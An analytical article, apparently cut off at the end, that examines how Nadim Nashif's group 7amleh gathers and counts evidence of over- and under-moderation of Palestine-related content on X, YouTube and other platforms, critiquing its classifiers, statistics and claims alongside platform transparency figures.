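# Nadim Nashif and 7amleh on how X, YouTube and TikTok moderate Palestine content

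## Who Nadim Nashif and 7amleh are, and how they gather evidence

Nadim Nashif is the co-founder and director of 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, a Palestinian digital rights organisation. He works from Haifa, a mixed Palestinian and Jewish port city in northern Israel. "7amleh", pronounced "hamleh", is Arabic for "campaign", and the organisation campaigns as well as doing research. Its *2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026) describes digital safety training for 1,131 people, a shareholder proposal at Meta and an annual forum with more than 1,300 participants. Its figures on content moderation therefore come from one side of a dispute. They shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but how 7amleh produces them deserves a close look.

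Nashif had followed the subject for years before the war that began in October 2023. According to the Columbia Journalism Review profile *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (2023), 7amleh began collecting individual cases in 2021, during protests over evictions in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. 7amleh put up a form where people could submit evidence that a platform had wrongly restricted their posts, and received roughly 500 submissions in about two weeks. Dozens of organisations then signed a letter to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta commissioned an outside audit. In 2022, the auditors found that Meta had removed both Arabic and Hebrew posts that broke no rule, but that its moderation disproportionately affected Arabic posts.

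Nashif and 7amleh complain of both over-moderation and under-moderation. They say platforms remove, restrict or hide Palestinian posts that the platforms' own rules, or human rights standards, would allow. In *New platform to monitor violations against Palestinian digital rights*, an article by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, Nashif said this was happening on all social media platforms. In a briefing from autumn 2023, 7amleh argued that companies censor Palestinians but leave up a great deal of Hebrew hate speech and incitement, meaning speech that calls for or encourages violence, hostility or discrimination. Nashif considers the difference political. He told CJR that Meta claims to enforce its rules equally for everybody, but "you check that claim and you find that it's not real." The CJR profile also mentions the Cyber Unit, the Israeli government office that asks platforms to take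 down content. It sent Google and Facebook more than 14,000 requests in 2018, by the Israeli state attorney's count, and the companies granted about 90% of them.

7amleh gathers evidence for the two complaints in different ways. Once a platform removes a post, outsiders can no longer see it, so 7amleh depends on the person who wrote it to report the removal through its site, 7or. Hateful posts that stay up are public, so 7amleh collects and counts them with an automated monitor, the Violence Indicator.

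### Classifiers and thresholds

Platforms and 7amleh both rely on classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort posts into categories, such as hateful or not hateful. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and it scores each new post on how likely it is to belong to a category. The platform picks a confidence threshold, the score a post must reach before the platform acts on it. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more posts that break no rules.

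7amleh's main example comes from Meta. Citing a Wall Street Journal article on Meta's internal debates, 7amleh's autumn 2023 briefing stated that the company had lowered its threshold for acting on Palestinian content from 80% to 25% because of the larger volume of violating content in Arabic. Meta would have left a post that scores 40% alone under the old threshold, but acts on it under the new one. If the scores accurately reflect the chance that a post breaks the rules, six in ten posts that score 40% break no rules, as do three in four that score 25%.

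That makes more wrongful restrictions very likely, but it doesn't show how many there were, because that depends on how many posts scored between 25% and 80%. It also concerns Meta, and the briefing contains no comparable figure for X, YouTube or TikTok.

A classifier also needs enough labelled examples in the language it judges. 7amleh says Meta acknowledged in internal documents that its Hebrew classifier for Instagram comments lacked data. 7amleh also thinks the amount of hateful Hebrew content on X is probably due to the lack of any Hebrew classifier.

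### 7or, where users report

7amleh opened 7or (Arabic for "free"), the Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations, in November 2021. The site's front page, *We monitor, document, follow up*, describes how 7amleh handles reports. Users get an immediate confirmation when they submit a report. 7amleh's staff check it and write back if anything is missing. They escalate the case to the company concerned, add it to the site's charts, and later tell the user the outcome. Anyone who asks can also get a referral for psychological or legal support.

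The evidence varies in strength. Submissions in late 2023 included screenshots of blocked comments and hidden hashtags, and Instagram stories about Palestine that drew far fewer views than the same person's other posts. A removal notice is fairly solid proof that a platform removed something. A drop in views could come from reduced visibility, where a platform shows a post to fewer people without removing it, but followers may also have scrolled past. 7amleh has called its 7or cases "verified", but the steps on its site do not include a test for telling reduced visibility from lack of interest, or for deciding whether a removed post complied with the platform's rules.

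7or also counts incidents that don't result from moderation decisions. Hacking remains one of its categories of "digital rights violation", alongside removals and hate speech. TRT World interviewed Faten Alwan, a journalist in Ramallah, about a case that involved both hacking and moderation. In May 2021, TikTok temporarily blocked her account, and hackers got into her Facebook and Instagram accounts. 7amleh helped her recover the TikTok and Instagram accounts.

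7amleh's headline totals combine censorship by platforms with harmful content posted by other people. Its annual review, *Hashtag Palestine 2025* (Qadi, 2026), counts 3,452 violations for 2025. Of these, 538 were cases of censorship, such as takedowns, suspensions and restrictions, and 2,910 were cases of harmful content, mainly hate speech and incitement. The other four were Palestinian accounts suspended by payment or service companies, including GoFundMe, PayPal and Mailchimp. So more than four-fifths of the total concerns what other people did to Palestinians online, which the platforms failed to prevent or remove. The share was smaller in 2023, for which 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index* (2024) counts 2,749 cases of violent and hateful Hebrew content out of 4,400. In 2025, 7amleh escalated only 295 of the censorship cases and 1,271 of the harmful content cases to the companies.

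### What the platform counts can and cannot show

7amleh's *Quarterly Report January* (2026) reports 908 cases from January to March 2026, with the most on X. Sada Social, another Palestinian monitoring group, ranked the platforms differently for 2024. Global Voices' *Digital erasure*, an article on Sada Social's yearly index, reports more than 25,000 violations against Palestinian content, with Instagram first and X a distant fourth.

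| Platform | 7or cases, January–March 2026 | Share of 7or cases | Sada Social's share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 261 | 29% | 12% |
| Instagram | 214 | 24% | 31% |
| Facebook | 200 | 22% | 24% |
| TikTok | 150 | 17% | 27% |
| Telegram | 55 | 6% | no separate figure |
| YouTube | 22 | 2% | no separate figure |

The figures cover different years, but most of the disagreement over X probably comes from what each group counted. All 261 of 7or's X cases were violent content aimed at Palestinians, and none were removals or suspensions. Sada Social's percentages cover the suppression of Palestinian posts. It counted incitement separately and found more than 87,000 instances in 2024, 41% of them on Telegram and 35% on X. Read that way, the two monitors agree that X's problem is mostly the violent content and incitement it leaves up.

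Sada Social and 7or agree much less about Telegram. Days of Palestine (2026) reported that Sada Social recorded 849 violations in April 2026 and attributed 803 of them to users rather than platforms. Of those 803, 406 were on Telegram, whereas 7or logged 55 Telegram cases in a whole quarter. Sada Social probably counted more because its staff search Telegram for violations and 7or's users don't. Hateful channels there can hardly have multiplied that fast.

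7or collects reports that people volunteer and doesn't know how many Palestinian posts platforms remove in total, so its counts can't show how often those removals are wrong. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of a platform's removals to see what share broke no rule. The 30 content removals reported to 7or in the first quarter of 2026 would be a large share of the total if platforms had taken down a hundred Palestinian posts in those months, but a tiny share if they had taken down a million.

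The number of complaints also depends on how much people post and whether they report problems to 7amleh. 7amleh received about 1,100 complaints in 2022 and more than 1,400 in the seven weeks after 7 October 2023. Platforms may well have made more mistakes in those weeks, but people were also posting far more about Palestine, and more of them had heard of 7amleh. In 2026 the monthly figure fell from 307 in May to 114 in June, and 7amleh cautions in its *Quarterly Report April* (2026) that the drop may reflect users' reporting habits rather than fewer violations. The rankings of platforms are also unstable. In August 2025 7amleh logged 137 cases on Instagram and 94 on Facebook; in December it logged 33 on Instagram and 118 on Facebook.

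7amleh's figures also contain errors. The platform figures for April to June 2026 add up to 812, although the quarter's total is 727, and the numbers for Instagram, Facebook and TikTok are identical to the previous quarter's. This would matter to anyone trying to follow a platform from one quarter to the next, and it makes the January to March figures the latest usable ones. In November 2023, 7amleh (2023) announced 1,447 cases, but the 573 restrictions or takedowns and 904 posts it counted add up to 1,477. An error like this hardly matters to the argument.

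7or can establish that particular mistakes happen, most clearly when a company reviews its decision and restores the post or account. It also shows what kinds of restriction people run into. A few hundred documented cases are plenty for both purposes.

### The Violence Indicator

7amleh launched the Violence Indicator in October 2023 to count violent and hateful Hebrew posts against Palestinians. According to *Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025), the system searches X for posts that contain words or hashtags from a list of hateful and violent terms, while on Facebook 7amleh collects posts from a list of several hundred pages, then the comments under them.

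Next, 7amleh's own classifiers, trained on examples its team labelled, detect whether a text contains hate speech and classify its motive as political, racial, religious, gender-based or other. Large language models similar to the GPT models behind ChatGPT then sort the text into finer categories. The 7or site shows running totals of the results.

A keyword search on X selects posts that already look suspicious, so the Indicator's totals do not show what share of all Hebrew posts on X is hateful. Its definition is also broad, covering direct calls for violence, hoping for harm, approving of violence, and pejorative language about a group. Some of the posts it counts may therefore be allowed under a platform's rules, and leaving those up is not under-moderation in the strict sense.

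Totals from different years are also hard to compare. X changed its data access terms in January 2024, and Salahat and Qadi warn against reading any later fall in the numbers as a fall in hate speech. Rising costs changed the rate of collection again that September. The warning applies to the Indicator's Hebrew total, which fell from about 12.5 million posts in 2024 to 125,947 in 2025.

7amleh added an Arabic version in July 2024 (7amleh, 2024). It is designed to detect violence and hate speech among Palestinians, and nearly half of the 261,000 items it first detected were gender-based. Its totals can't be compared directly with the Hebrew ones because it was not designed to measure Arabic incitement against Israelis.

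Salahat and Qadi estimate that the system is 84% accurate. They do not describe the posts they tested it on, or report separately how often it flags harmless posts and how often it misses hateful ones.

### The offensive Hebrew corpus

*Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT*, a 2023 paper that Nashif co-wrote with three researchers at Birzeit University in the West Bank, describes in more detail how to build such a classifier. Hamad, Jarrar and colleagues collected 15,881 tweets from December 2020 and January 2021 by searching for 55 Hebrew keywords, some violent ("slaughter", "burn") and others ordinary words in the news ("Gaza", "settler"). Annotators gave each tweet one or more of five labels: abusive, hate, violence, pornographic, or not offensive.

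The annotators were three graduate students, all Palestinians from Haifa who speak Arabic and Hebrew, working under an expert. According to the paper, each student labelled about 5,300 tweets and the expert reviewed them all. In slides for a December 2023 talk, Hamad and colleagues instead say that each student labelled 2,000 and the expert labelled the remaining 9,000 or so. The researchers could not measure how often independent annotators agreed. An outside reader checked 3,355 of the labels and made only 73 changes to the offensive categories, which is encouraging, though people revising existing labels tend to leave them alone.

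Only 1,200 tweets, under 8%, were offensive, and 14,681 were not. A model trained on that set could score 92% by labeling every tweet not offensive. Hamad and colleagues therefore kept the 1,200 offensive tweets and drew 1,300 of the others at random. They used this smaller set to fine-tune HeBERT and AlephBERT, two models pretrained on large amounts of Hebrew text. On 500 tweets held back for testing, HeBERT was right 63% of the time and AlephBERT 68%, where always guessing "not offensive" would be right about 52% of the time. When the models were trained and tested on an existing set of Facebook comments, HeBERT scored 79% and AlephBERT 86%. Adding the new tweets to the training data raised HeBERT's score to 81% but lowered AlephBERT's to 82% or less. The team suspects that the two sets of annotators had different ideas of what is offensive.

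No published description links this model to the Violence Indicator. Hamad and colleagues do not mention the Indicator in their paper or slides, which show only a prototype dashboard for the accounts of 75 Israeli politicians. SinaLab's download page for the data, *Hebrew Corpus*, does not mention it either, and 7amleh does not name the corpus when it explains the Indicator. The 68% therefore cannot be taken as the Indicator's score. The paper does show how hard the task is and how much the result depends on who labelled the data.

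### What 84% accuracy means for a count

How useful 84% accuracy is depends on how many of the collected posts are hateful. The following figures are an illustration, not 7amleh's data. Suppose the system examines 100,000 posts and correctly classifies 84% of the hateful ones and 84% of the harmless ones.

| | If 10% are hateful | If 60% are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 10,000 | 60,000 |
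| Hateful posts flagged | 8,400 | 50,400 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 14,400 | 6,400 |
| All flags | 22,800 | 56,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 37% | about 89% |

If few posts in the batch are hateful, most flags are wrong, because even a small error rate on 90,000 harmless posts produces many mistakes. The published total would then be more than twice the true one. If many posts are hateful, missed posts nearly offset the false flags, and the total is slightly too low.

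The Birzeit corpus, which also came from a keyword search, would suggest that the Indicator's case is closer to the left-hand column, but 7amleh's early results suggest the opposite. 7amleh (2023) reported that the Indicator had flagged over 103,000 of the 120,000 posts it collected between 7 and 18 October, or 86%. A harsher list of keywords, a broader definition and the first days of a war could explain much of the gap between 8% and 86%.

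If the system classified 84% of those 120,000 posts correctly, then at most 19,200 classifications were wrong, and at least 83,800 of the 103,000 flags were correct. That is about four in five, a respectable result for 7amleh. But the same assumption implies that the model flagged more of the harmless posts than it let through, since it raised 103,000 flags and made only 100,800 correct classifications. The 84% is also an estimate 7amleh published in 2025, so it may not hold for the system's first two weeks. People could settle the matter by reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts without knowing how the model had classified them, but Salahat and Qadi report no such check.

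## Hebrew incitement on X under Elon Musk

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July, and 7amleh says it has since become a hotbed of incitement against Palestinians. 7amleh studied Hebrew Twitter posts about the village of Huwara months before it launched the Violence Indicator, but both projects date from after the purchase, so neither can show whether Musk made incitement worse. Some of the problem probably predates him. *The Real-World Impact of Online Incitement on Palestinians and Other Vulnerable Communities* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2023) cites an assessment from before Musk's mass layoffs, which found that Twitter lacked the staff and language skills to operate globally.

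### The Huwara study

In February 2023 a Palestinian gunman killed two Israeli settlers, and on the evening of the 26th a crowd of settlers stormed Huwara, a Palestinian village in the northern West Bank. They attacked residents and destroyed homes, crops and vehicles, and one Palestinian was shot dead.

7amleh collected more than 15,000 Hebrew tweets from January to March 2023 that carried the hashtag "Huwara" or "Wipe out Huwara". It ran them through a sentiment analysis algorithm, which classifies the tone of a text as positive, negative or neutral. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, who was 7amleh's EU advocacy officer, more than 80% of the tweets incited violence, racism and hatred.

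A tone score can't establish that a tweet is incitement. An Israeli who tweeted "#Huwara, what a disgrace, I am ashamed of these rioters" would also have scored as negative. Many of the tweets surely were inciting, since one of the two hashtags is a call to destroy the village, but the 80% figure covers hostility of every kind, including hostility to the attackers.

The link with the attack is weaker still. When it released the study, 7amleh (2023) said that the tweets "contributed to the implementation of a number of attacks by settlers". But negative tweets averaged 188 a day in the month after the attack, or about 5,600 over thirty days. That is nearly half of all the negative tweets in the sample, and they can't have caused an attack that had already happened. They could have encouraged later attacks, as Domínguez de Olazábal argues. As for the earlier tweets, the killing of the two settlers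 would have provoked angry posts and a violent crowd whether or not one influenced the other. To show influence, 7amleh would need evidence that some of the attackers had read the tweets or used them to organise.

Nashif has made the claim more strongly over time. In October 2023, 7amleh (2023) quoted him warning that a new wave of posts "can potentially translate into real-world attacks on Palestinians", as he said incitement on the platform had done before. A month later, 7amleh quoted him saying that incitement on X "led to organized attacks by Israeli settlers". The warning is reasonable, and a platform shouldn't wait for proof of a past attack before acting on calls for another. But 7amleh's clearest example of online organising comes from Telegram, where it says the moderators of some groups posted Palestinians' addresses and called on followers to plan attacks.

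The Huwara study is better evidence about moderation. Domínguez de Olazábal says Twitter took down none of the inciting posts 7amleh identified. She doesn't say how many there were or how long 7amleh waited before checking, but removing none is bad on almost any assumption.

### The counts after 7 October 2023

After the Hamas attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza, 7amleh published rapidly growing totals. The daily averages in this table are those totals divided by the number of days they cover. The early November average is approximate because 7amleh's briefing gives no exact end date.

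| Period | Hebrew posts counted | Average per day | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2023 | about 7 million | 26,000 | several |
| 7–11 October 2023 | over 19,000 | 3,800 | X only |
| 7–18 October 2023 | over 103,000 | 8,600 | several, mostly X |
| 6 October–early November 2023 | over 590,000 | about 20,000 | several, mostly X |
| 7 October–14 November 2023 | over 1 million | 26,000 | several, mostly X |
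| All of 2023 | over 10 million | 27,000 | three, 75% on X |
| All of 2024 | 12,482,041 | 34,000 | X and Facebook, 79% on X |
| All of 2025 | 125,947 | 345 | X and Facebook, 90% on X |

The daily average for 7 to 18 October is only a third of the average for the nine months before the war. Hebrew incitement can hardly have fallen by two-thirds just after the Hamas attack. The Indicator was new and must have been collecting a much smaller share of posts. The climb from 19,000 to a million therefore reflects the growth of 7amleh's monitoring as well as the continuing flow of posts, and doesn't measure how steeply incitement rose.

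7amleh later put the average after 7 October at 23 posts a minute, or about 33,000 a day. That would be nearly 30% more than in the first nine months of 2023, a large increase, but much smaller than the running totals suggest. The comparison assumes that 7amleh collected posts the same way before and after October, which the mid-October figures make doubtful.

The headlines also went beyond the data. 7amleh called all of the first 19,000 posts "violent tweets", but half were hate speech and 30% belonged to a category that combined fake news with promoting violence and incitement, so at most 5,700 promoted violence. Maktoob Media reported that by 18 October, 63% of the flagged posts had political or nationalist motives and 34% had racist ones.

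### 7amleh's case against X

In the autumn 2023 briefing, 7amleh complained that X probably lacked a Hebrew classifier and showed little interest in working with civil society. The second complaint matters because 7amleh relies on contacts inside companies to get a dangerous post removed or a journalist's account restored.

7amleh also criticised two measures that X uses instead of removing posts, even posts that 7amleh thinks could lead to deaths. One is Community Notes, which are short comments that users write and rate, and that X attaches to posts that may mislead. The other is labels saying that X has limited a post's visibility, and 7amleh complained about their use on accounts with large followings.

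X (2023) defended Community Notes in a statement on the war. It said that people who read a note were on average 30% less likely to agree with the substance of the original post, and that people shared posts with notes less. That is a good reason to add notes to old videos passed off as new, but a note can't address a post that calls for Gaza to be burned, because the post makes no factual claim to correct.

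7amleh was milder about over-moderation on X, saying that the platform censored Palestinians less than Meta did. It attributed this to X's "erratic approach to freedom of speech" rather than to any concern for Palestinians. 7amleh has not dropped the complaint altogether, and Abukhater's *Position Paper on the Impact of X (formerly Twitter)'s Content Moderation Policies* discusses "impulsive censorship" as well as the persistence of hate speech.

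The briefing's example is Palestine Action US, the American offshoot of a British activist group. In October 2023 its account stopped gaining followers. Users and campaigners accused X of suppressing it, and the problem ended after three days of public pressure. The account soon went from almost no followers to more than 200,000. The sudden jump suggests that something had been blocking people from following it, although the row itself must also have brought in many of the new followers. 7amleh put the word "glitch" in quotation marks. Its suspicion is understandable, but a technical fault and a deliberate restriction would look the same from outside.

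Gizmodo described a similar case later in the war. Users found they could not follow Younis Tirawi, a Palestinian journalist who covers Gaza, and many of his existing followers seemed to have disappeared. A second case makes an accidental fault somewhat less likely, but two accounts are too few to establish a pattern on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, where some accounts will break for no political reason.

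### Does X moderate Hebrew at all?

In the 2024 index, Salahat and Qadi attributed 9,863,060 violent or hateful Hebrew posts to X and 2,618,981 to Facebook, even though 87% of Israeli users are on Facebook and only 37% are on X. If the two totals were comparable, X would have about nine times as many such posts per Israeli user. Salahat and Qadi say the contrast "proves" that X doesn't moderate violent Hebrew content at all, though elsewhere in the index they qualify this with "almost".

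The totals for X and Facebook aren't comparable, because 7amleh's keyword search on X could pick up a matching post from any public account, while its Facebook data came only from chosen pages. The Facebook data would have missed hateful posts on personal profiles or in groups outside the list. Facebook could have had more hateful Hebrew posts than X and still had a much lower total in 7amleh's count.

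Salahat and Qadi add that most of the violent posts come from X, although their Facebook data cover twice as many users. But the X data cover people who used a word from a list of hateful terms, while the Facebook data cover people who left a comment, on any topic, on a page. The X data would therefore include more hateful posters even if the two platforms had identical users and rules.

Even with better sampling, a count of hateful posts wouldn't measure moderation, because it depends on both how many such posts people write and how many the company removes. X could have the higher count because its Israeli users argue about politics more. And if X responds to a hateful post by showing it to fewer people, the post stays online and the Indicator can still count it.

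Even if half of the index's 9.9 million flags on X were wrong, and X's rules allowed half of the remaining posts, nearly 2.5 million rule-breaking posts would still have been online long enough for 7amleh to collect them. X may have removed some of them afterwards, but that number is hard to reconcile with effective moderation of Hebrew.

### The hundredfold fall in 2025

A year later the Indicator's total was 99% lower. Qadi reports 112,725 posts on X and 13,222 on Facebook for 2025, and gives no reason for the drop. The only explanations 7amleh has published are the two warnings in the 2024 index, about X's data access rules and the rising cost of collection.

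X's rule change on 28 January 2024 explains little of the drop, since the Indicator still recorded its highest peaks of that year in June, July and August. The change also could not have affected Facebook, where the count fell almost 200-fold, compared with almost 90-fold on X. The cost of data collection is a more likely explanation, because both totals would have fallen if 7amleh cut back its collection further in 2025.

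The engagement figures also suggest that in 2025 7amleh was collecting a small set of prominent posts and missing the many that hardly anyone reads. The flagged posts drew about 187 million interactions in 2024, an average of 15 per post, and 6.9 million in 2025, an average of 55. It's possible, but less likely, that hateful posts became more popular.

Some of the fall could be real, since there were ceasefires in Gaza in 2025. 7amleh could help readers judge by publishing how many posts the Indicator examined each year, as it did in October 2023, when it reported 120,000. Without those numbers, the yearly totals can't support claims that incitement rose in 2024 or fell in 2025.

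### X's reply and its own figures

X has not answered 7amleh directly. On 18 October 2023, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited the company to respond to the allegations about Hebrew posts and the restriction of Palestinian accounts, but X did not reply, according to the centre's *X Corp did not respond to allegations of contributing to hate speech* (2023).

Between 7 October 2023 and 7 January 2024, X acted on more than 778,000 pieces of content about the conflict, according to its *TERREG Report 2023*, which an EU regulation on terrorist content requires. It also removed over 5,000 accounts of violent groups in the region, including Hamas. X did not break down the 778,000 by language. Even if all of them had been in Hebrew, the total would be lower than the million posts that 7amleh counted across platforms in the first five and a half weeks.

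The Daily Dot found that X's transparency report from autumn 2023 listed 12 Arabic-speaking moderators and two Hebrew-speaking ones. X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), which covers October 2023 to March 2024, listed 27 Arabic speakers and still two Hebrew speakers, out of 1,726 moderators working on posts from around the world. If both Hebrew speakers read one post a minute for eight hours, they would get through 960 a day, while the Indicator flagged about 27,000 a day on X in 2024.

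Two people are too few to cover Hebrew around the clock during a war. The gap between 27 and two isn't in itself evidence of bias, because Arabic has dozens of times as many speakers as Hebrew.

X may since have lost even those two Hebrew moderators. In a later report, X lists a primary language for each of its 1,275 moderators. All of them have English or one of six other European languages as their primary language, and none has Hebrew or Arabic. Some may speak Hebrew or Arabic as a second language, since X lists second languages only for the EU.

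Euronews (2024) reported in May that the European Commission had asked X why it had cut its moderators by 20% since October 2023. A company representative replied that automated tools were more effective than people.

X's figures show that it relies heavily on those tools to moderate hateful conduct and rarely removes posts. In the same October to March period, it put labels that restrict reach on 475,708 posts and removed 3,598. Software applied 92% of the labels without human review. Users challenged few of the labels, but X upheld more than half of their complaints about restricted reach (6,387 of 11,650).

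X treats calls for violence differently, having removed 194,657 posts under its violent speech policy and labelled only 5,359. So a Hebrew post that insults Palestinians would probably get a label at most, while one that calls for killing them should be removed under X's normal practice. 7amleh's totals combine both kinds of post, so they can't be used to measure how often X fails to enforce its own rules.

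7amleh's suspicion that X has no Hebrew classifier matters more than the number of moderators. If X's software can't judge Hebrew, Hebrew posts bypass the process that handles nearly all hateful conduct on the platform and depend on a handful of people instead. X describes its machine-learning systems at length in its transparency reports but doesn't say which languages they cover.

Elhusseiny (2025), in *Grok Suspends Hebrew Translations on X*, reported that X had switched off automatic translation from Hebrew, and only Hebrew, in November 2025. The explanation, that literal translations had been spreading inflammatory content to a worldwide audience, came from Grok, the chatbot built into X. Grok is an unreliable source on the company's motives. When it gave a reason for its own suspension that August, Musk said that it didn't "actually know why it was suspended". Critics accused X of hiding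 Israeli calls for violence from the rest of the world. Switching off translation removes no posts, so Palestinians who read Hebrew are as exposed to them as before.

### Antisemitic posts on X

Other groups have tested X's enforcement more directly by reporting posts and checking whether they were removed. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk had sued earlier that year. The center reported 200 antisemitic, anti-Palestinian and anti-Muslim posts to X, and 98% were still online two weeks later. The sample is small and the center chose the posts itself, but X left up posts attacking Jews as well as posts attacking Palestinians.

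CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, has done this on a larger scale and for several platforms. In *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025* (2026), it gives the share of antisemitic posts that each company removed.

| Company | Removed, 2024 | Removed, 2025 | Removed, 2025, among posts CyberWell escalated as breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 65.1% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
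| Meta | 49.5% | 57.3% | 76.6% |
| YouTube | 17.5% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| X | 54.2% | 29.5% | 32.5% |

CyberWell is a trusted partner of TikTok, Meta and YouTube, which lets it send posts directly to their moderation teams. It lists no such arrangement with X, so part of the gap between X and TikTok may come from how the reports arrived. That can't easily explain why X's own rate nearly halved in a year. CyberWell links the fall to X's growing preference for limiting the visibility of posts, and says X often limited a post only after it had spread widely. The X posts that CyberWell flagged drew almost 30 million views.

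Some of the posts probably stayed up because X and CyberWell disagree about what counts as antisemitic. CyberWell uses the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, which critics say can cover some criticism of Israel. X's rules are looser than that definition. According to CyberWell, X allows posts that cast doubt on facts about the Holocaust as long as they don't target Jews explicitly. But X removed only a third of the posts that CyberWell judged to break X's own rules.

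These results suggest that X is more likely to leave Hebrew incitement up out of general neglect than to protect Israel. A company trying to protect Israel would have little reason to leave up most of the antisemitic posts that a Jewish group reports to it. If so, Hebrew fares especially badly because so few moderators can read it. However, CyberWell monitors only English and Arabic, so its rates can't show whether X treats Hebrew worse than other languages. Someone could test this by reporting a few hundred similar calls for violence in each of Hebrew and Arabic and comparing how many X takes down.

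## YouTube: government advertisements, penalised creators and deleted channels

Only 2% of the cases that users report to 7or involve YouTube, so 7amleh's criticism of the company relies mainly on two studies. In the earlier one, *Are YouTube's Policies Biased Towards Palestinians?*, Nazzal (2020) interviewed eleven journalists, activists and human rights workers, finding new participants through earlier ones. Their main complaint was that YouTube defines violence vaguely and applies the definition more strictly to Palestinians. One man said YouTube had deleted a video from his account but left it up when a friend in Europe posted it. The reason may have been his location or existing strikes on his account. Nazzal warns that the sample was small and open to selection bias. Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, later used the same research to argue that YouTube trains its algorithms to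 target Arabic videos, which the interviewees had no way of knowing.

### The Foreign Ministry's advertisements

Within days of the Hamas attack in October 2023, Israel's Foreign Ministry began paying YouTube to show its videos as advertisements, mostly in Western Europe and the United States. These ads are the main subject of 7amleh's April 2024 position paper, *YouTube’s Impact on Palestinian Digital Rights during the War on Gaza*. 7amleh counted about 200 of them in Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of ads run on Google's platforms. The same video can appear in many ads, and nine videos account for 108 of the 200.

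The most watched of the nine ads, with 4.6 million views, called for the return of Israeli children held hostage. Another showed rainbows and unicorns with text telling parents that Hamas had murdered 40 infants and asking them to "stand with us". Google defended this ad, saying the ministry had labelled it properly to keep it away from videos made for children. A third ad, "Crimes Against Humanity", showed body bags and a half-naked, apparently unconscious hostage in the back of a truck.

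Google's rules ban gruesome images and accounts of physical trauma in ads. *Report exposes Israeli support ads campaign with graphic content on X* (Martin, Goujard and Fuchs, 2023) says that Politico's reporters had tracked at least 75 of the ministry's ads by 17 October. After the reporters asked Google about the videos, it removed about 30 ads. If all of these were among the 75, Google had wrongly approved about 40% of the ads Politico was tracking. During an earlier round of fighting, VICE had also asked Google about an Israeli government ad showing rockets fired from Gaza, and Google said it had removed the ads.

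Ads that Google removes also disappear from the archive. 7amleh's total of 200 therefore probably leaves out the 30 it removed, and outsiders can't check what those ads showed or which rules they broke. Sophia Smith Galer, a British journalist following the campaign, saw ads appear in the archive and then disappear, but couldn't tell whether Google or the ministry had withdrawn them. 7amleh asks Google to keep removed ads in the archive, perhaps behind a warning. This is the best-supported recommendation in the position paper, because without those ads nobody outside Google can measure how often its review fails.

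7amleh's claim that the ads amounted to incitement is weaker. The paper's summary says they contributed to incitement of hatred "and even violence" against Palestinians, but its discussion says only that they "could be interpreted as incitement to violence". "Stand with us" is an appeal to support a country at war, not to hurt anyone, and 7amleh offers no evidence that anyone who saw the ads went on to hurt someone.

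### What the campaign cost

Smith Galer estimated that the ministry spent $7.1 million on YouTube, nearly all of it in France, Germany and Britain. The estimate came from Semrush, a marketing tool that doesn't disclose how it calculates its figures. TRT World's *Targeted ads* puts Germany's share at $1.9 million and Britain's at $1.1 million, which leaves about $4 million for France. But David Saranga, the ministry's head of digital, told Reuters at the end of October that the ministry had spent $1.5 million on internet advertising since the attack. 7amleh says this figure may or may not include YouTube.

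7amleh's own data suggest that $7.1 million is too high. 7amleh gives the usual price of a YouTube ad as one to three cents per view. The nine videos had about 9.7 million views by February 2024, which would have cost between $97,000 and $290,000. At three cents a view, the ministry would have needed 237 million views to spend $7.1 million. The rest of the campaign, including the removed ads, also had viewers, but it would have needed more than twenty times as many views as the nine videos to make up the difference.

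### How Google reviews ads

Google says it checks ads with AI "modeled on human reviewers' decisions" and that trained experts often handle complex or severe cases. In its *Washington Election Ads Information Request Form*, which people use to report political ads, Google warns that some ads that break the rules may run before it finds them. Advertisers can edit a rejected ad and try again. The automatic second review typically takes 24 to 48 hours, according to *Hacked political materials*, a help page on one of Google's ad policies.

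7amleh concludes that Google needs more human moderators, especially for advertisers that repeatedly break its rules. More human review seems sensible when a government is running dozens of ads about a war, but 7amleh doesn't know whether software or a person approved the 30 ads that Google later removed. If people approved them, Google may need clearer instructions more than extra staff.

### Strikes, labels and lost income

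The position paper's other subject is how YouTube penalises people who post ordinary videos about the war. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation and strikes for further ones. It permanently removes a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days, and can delete a channel immediately for a severe violation. Creators can appeal at each stage.

AboFlah, a YouTuber in Kuwait with nearly 37 million subscribers, said YouTube deleted his video "What happened in Palestine?" and gave him a warning strike. Richard Medhurst, a commentator in Britain, reported strikes, removals, age limits and demonetisation (the loss of advertising income), and suspected that his coverage of Gaza was the reason. Masteroogway, an American creator with more than six million subscribers, said YouTube demonetised him after he posted a video about a friend who was trapped in Gaza and whose mother had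 died in an air strike.

YouTube gave the channel Uncivilized Media a milder penalty, a graphic-content warning on its video about the lessons of the Algerian revolution for Gaza, although 7amleh saw no blood or gore in the video. YouTube classes such warnings as restrictions, and 7amleh infers that they reduce views.

7amleh chose these four cases, and for three of them the evidence is the creator's own account. Big channels post often, so a penalty that follows a video about Gaza may have another cause. YouTube's rules also allow it to withhold advertising from war videos whichever side they take. WIRED reported in a November 2023 article, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that YouTube's screening tools can flag videos showing violence, or profiting from war, as unsuitable for advertisers. Some Israeli creators were also unhappy with Google.

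The creators' complaint about explanations is more convincing. YouTube says it tells users what it removed and under which policy, yet several creators said they didn't know which video, word or image had caused the penalty. If they are right, YouTube is breaking its own promise, whatever its reason for penalising them. A creator who doesn't know what broke the rules can't appeal effectively and may avoid the subject of Gaza.

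### Comparing ads with ordinary videos

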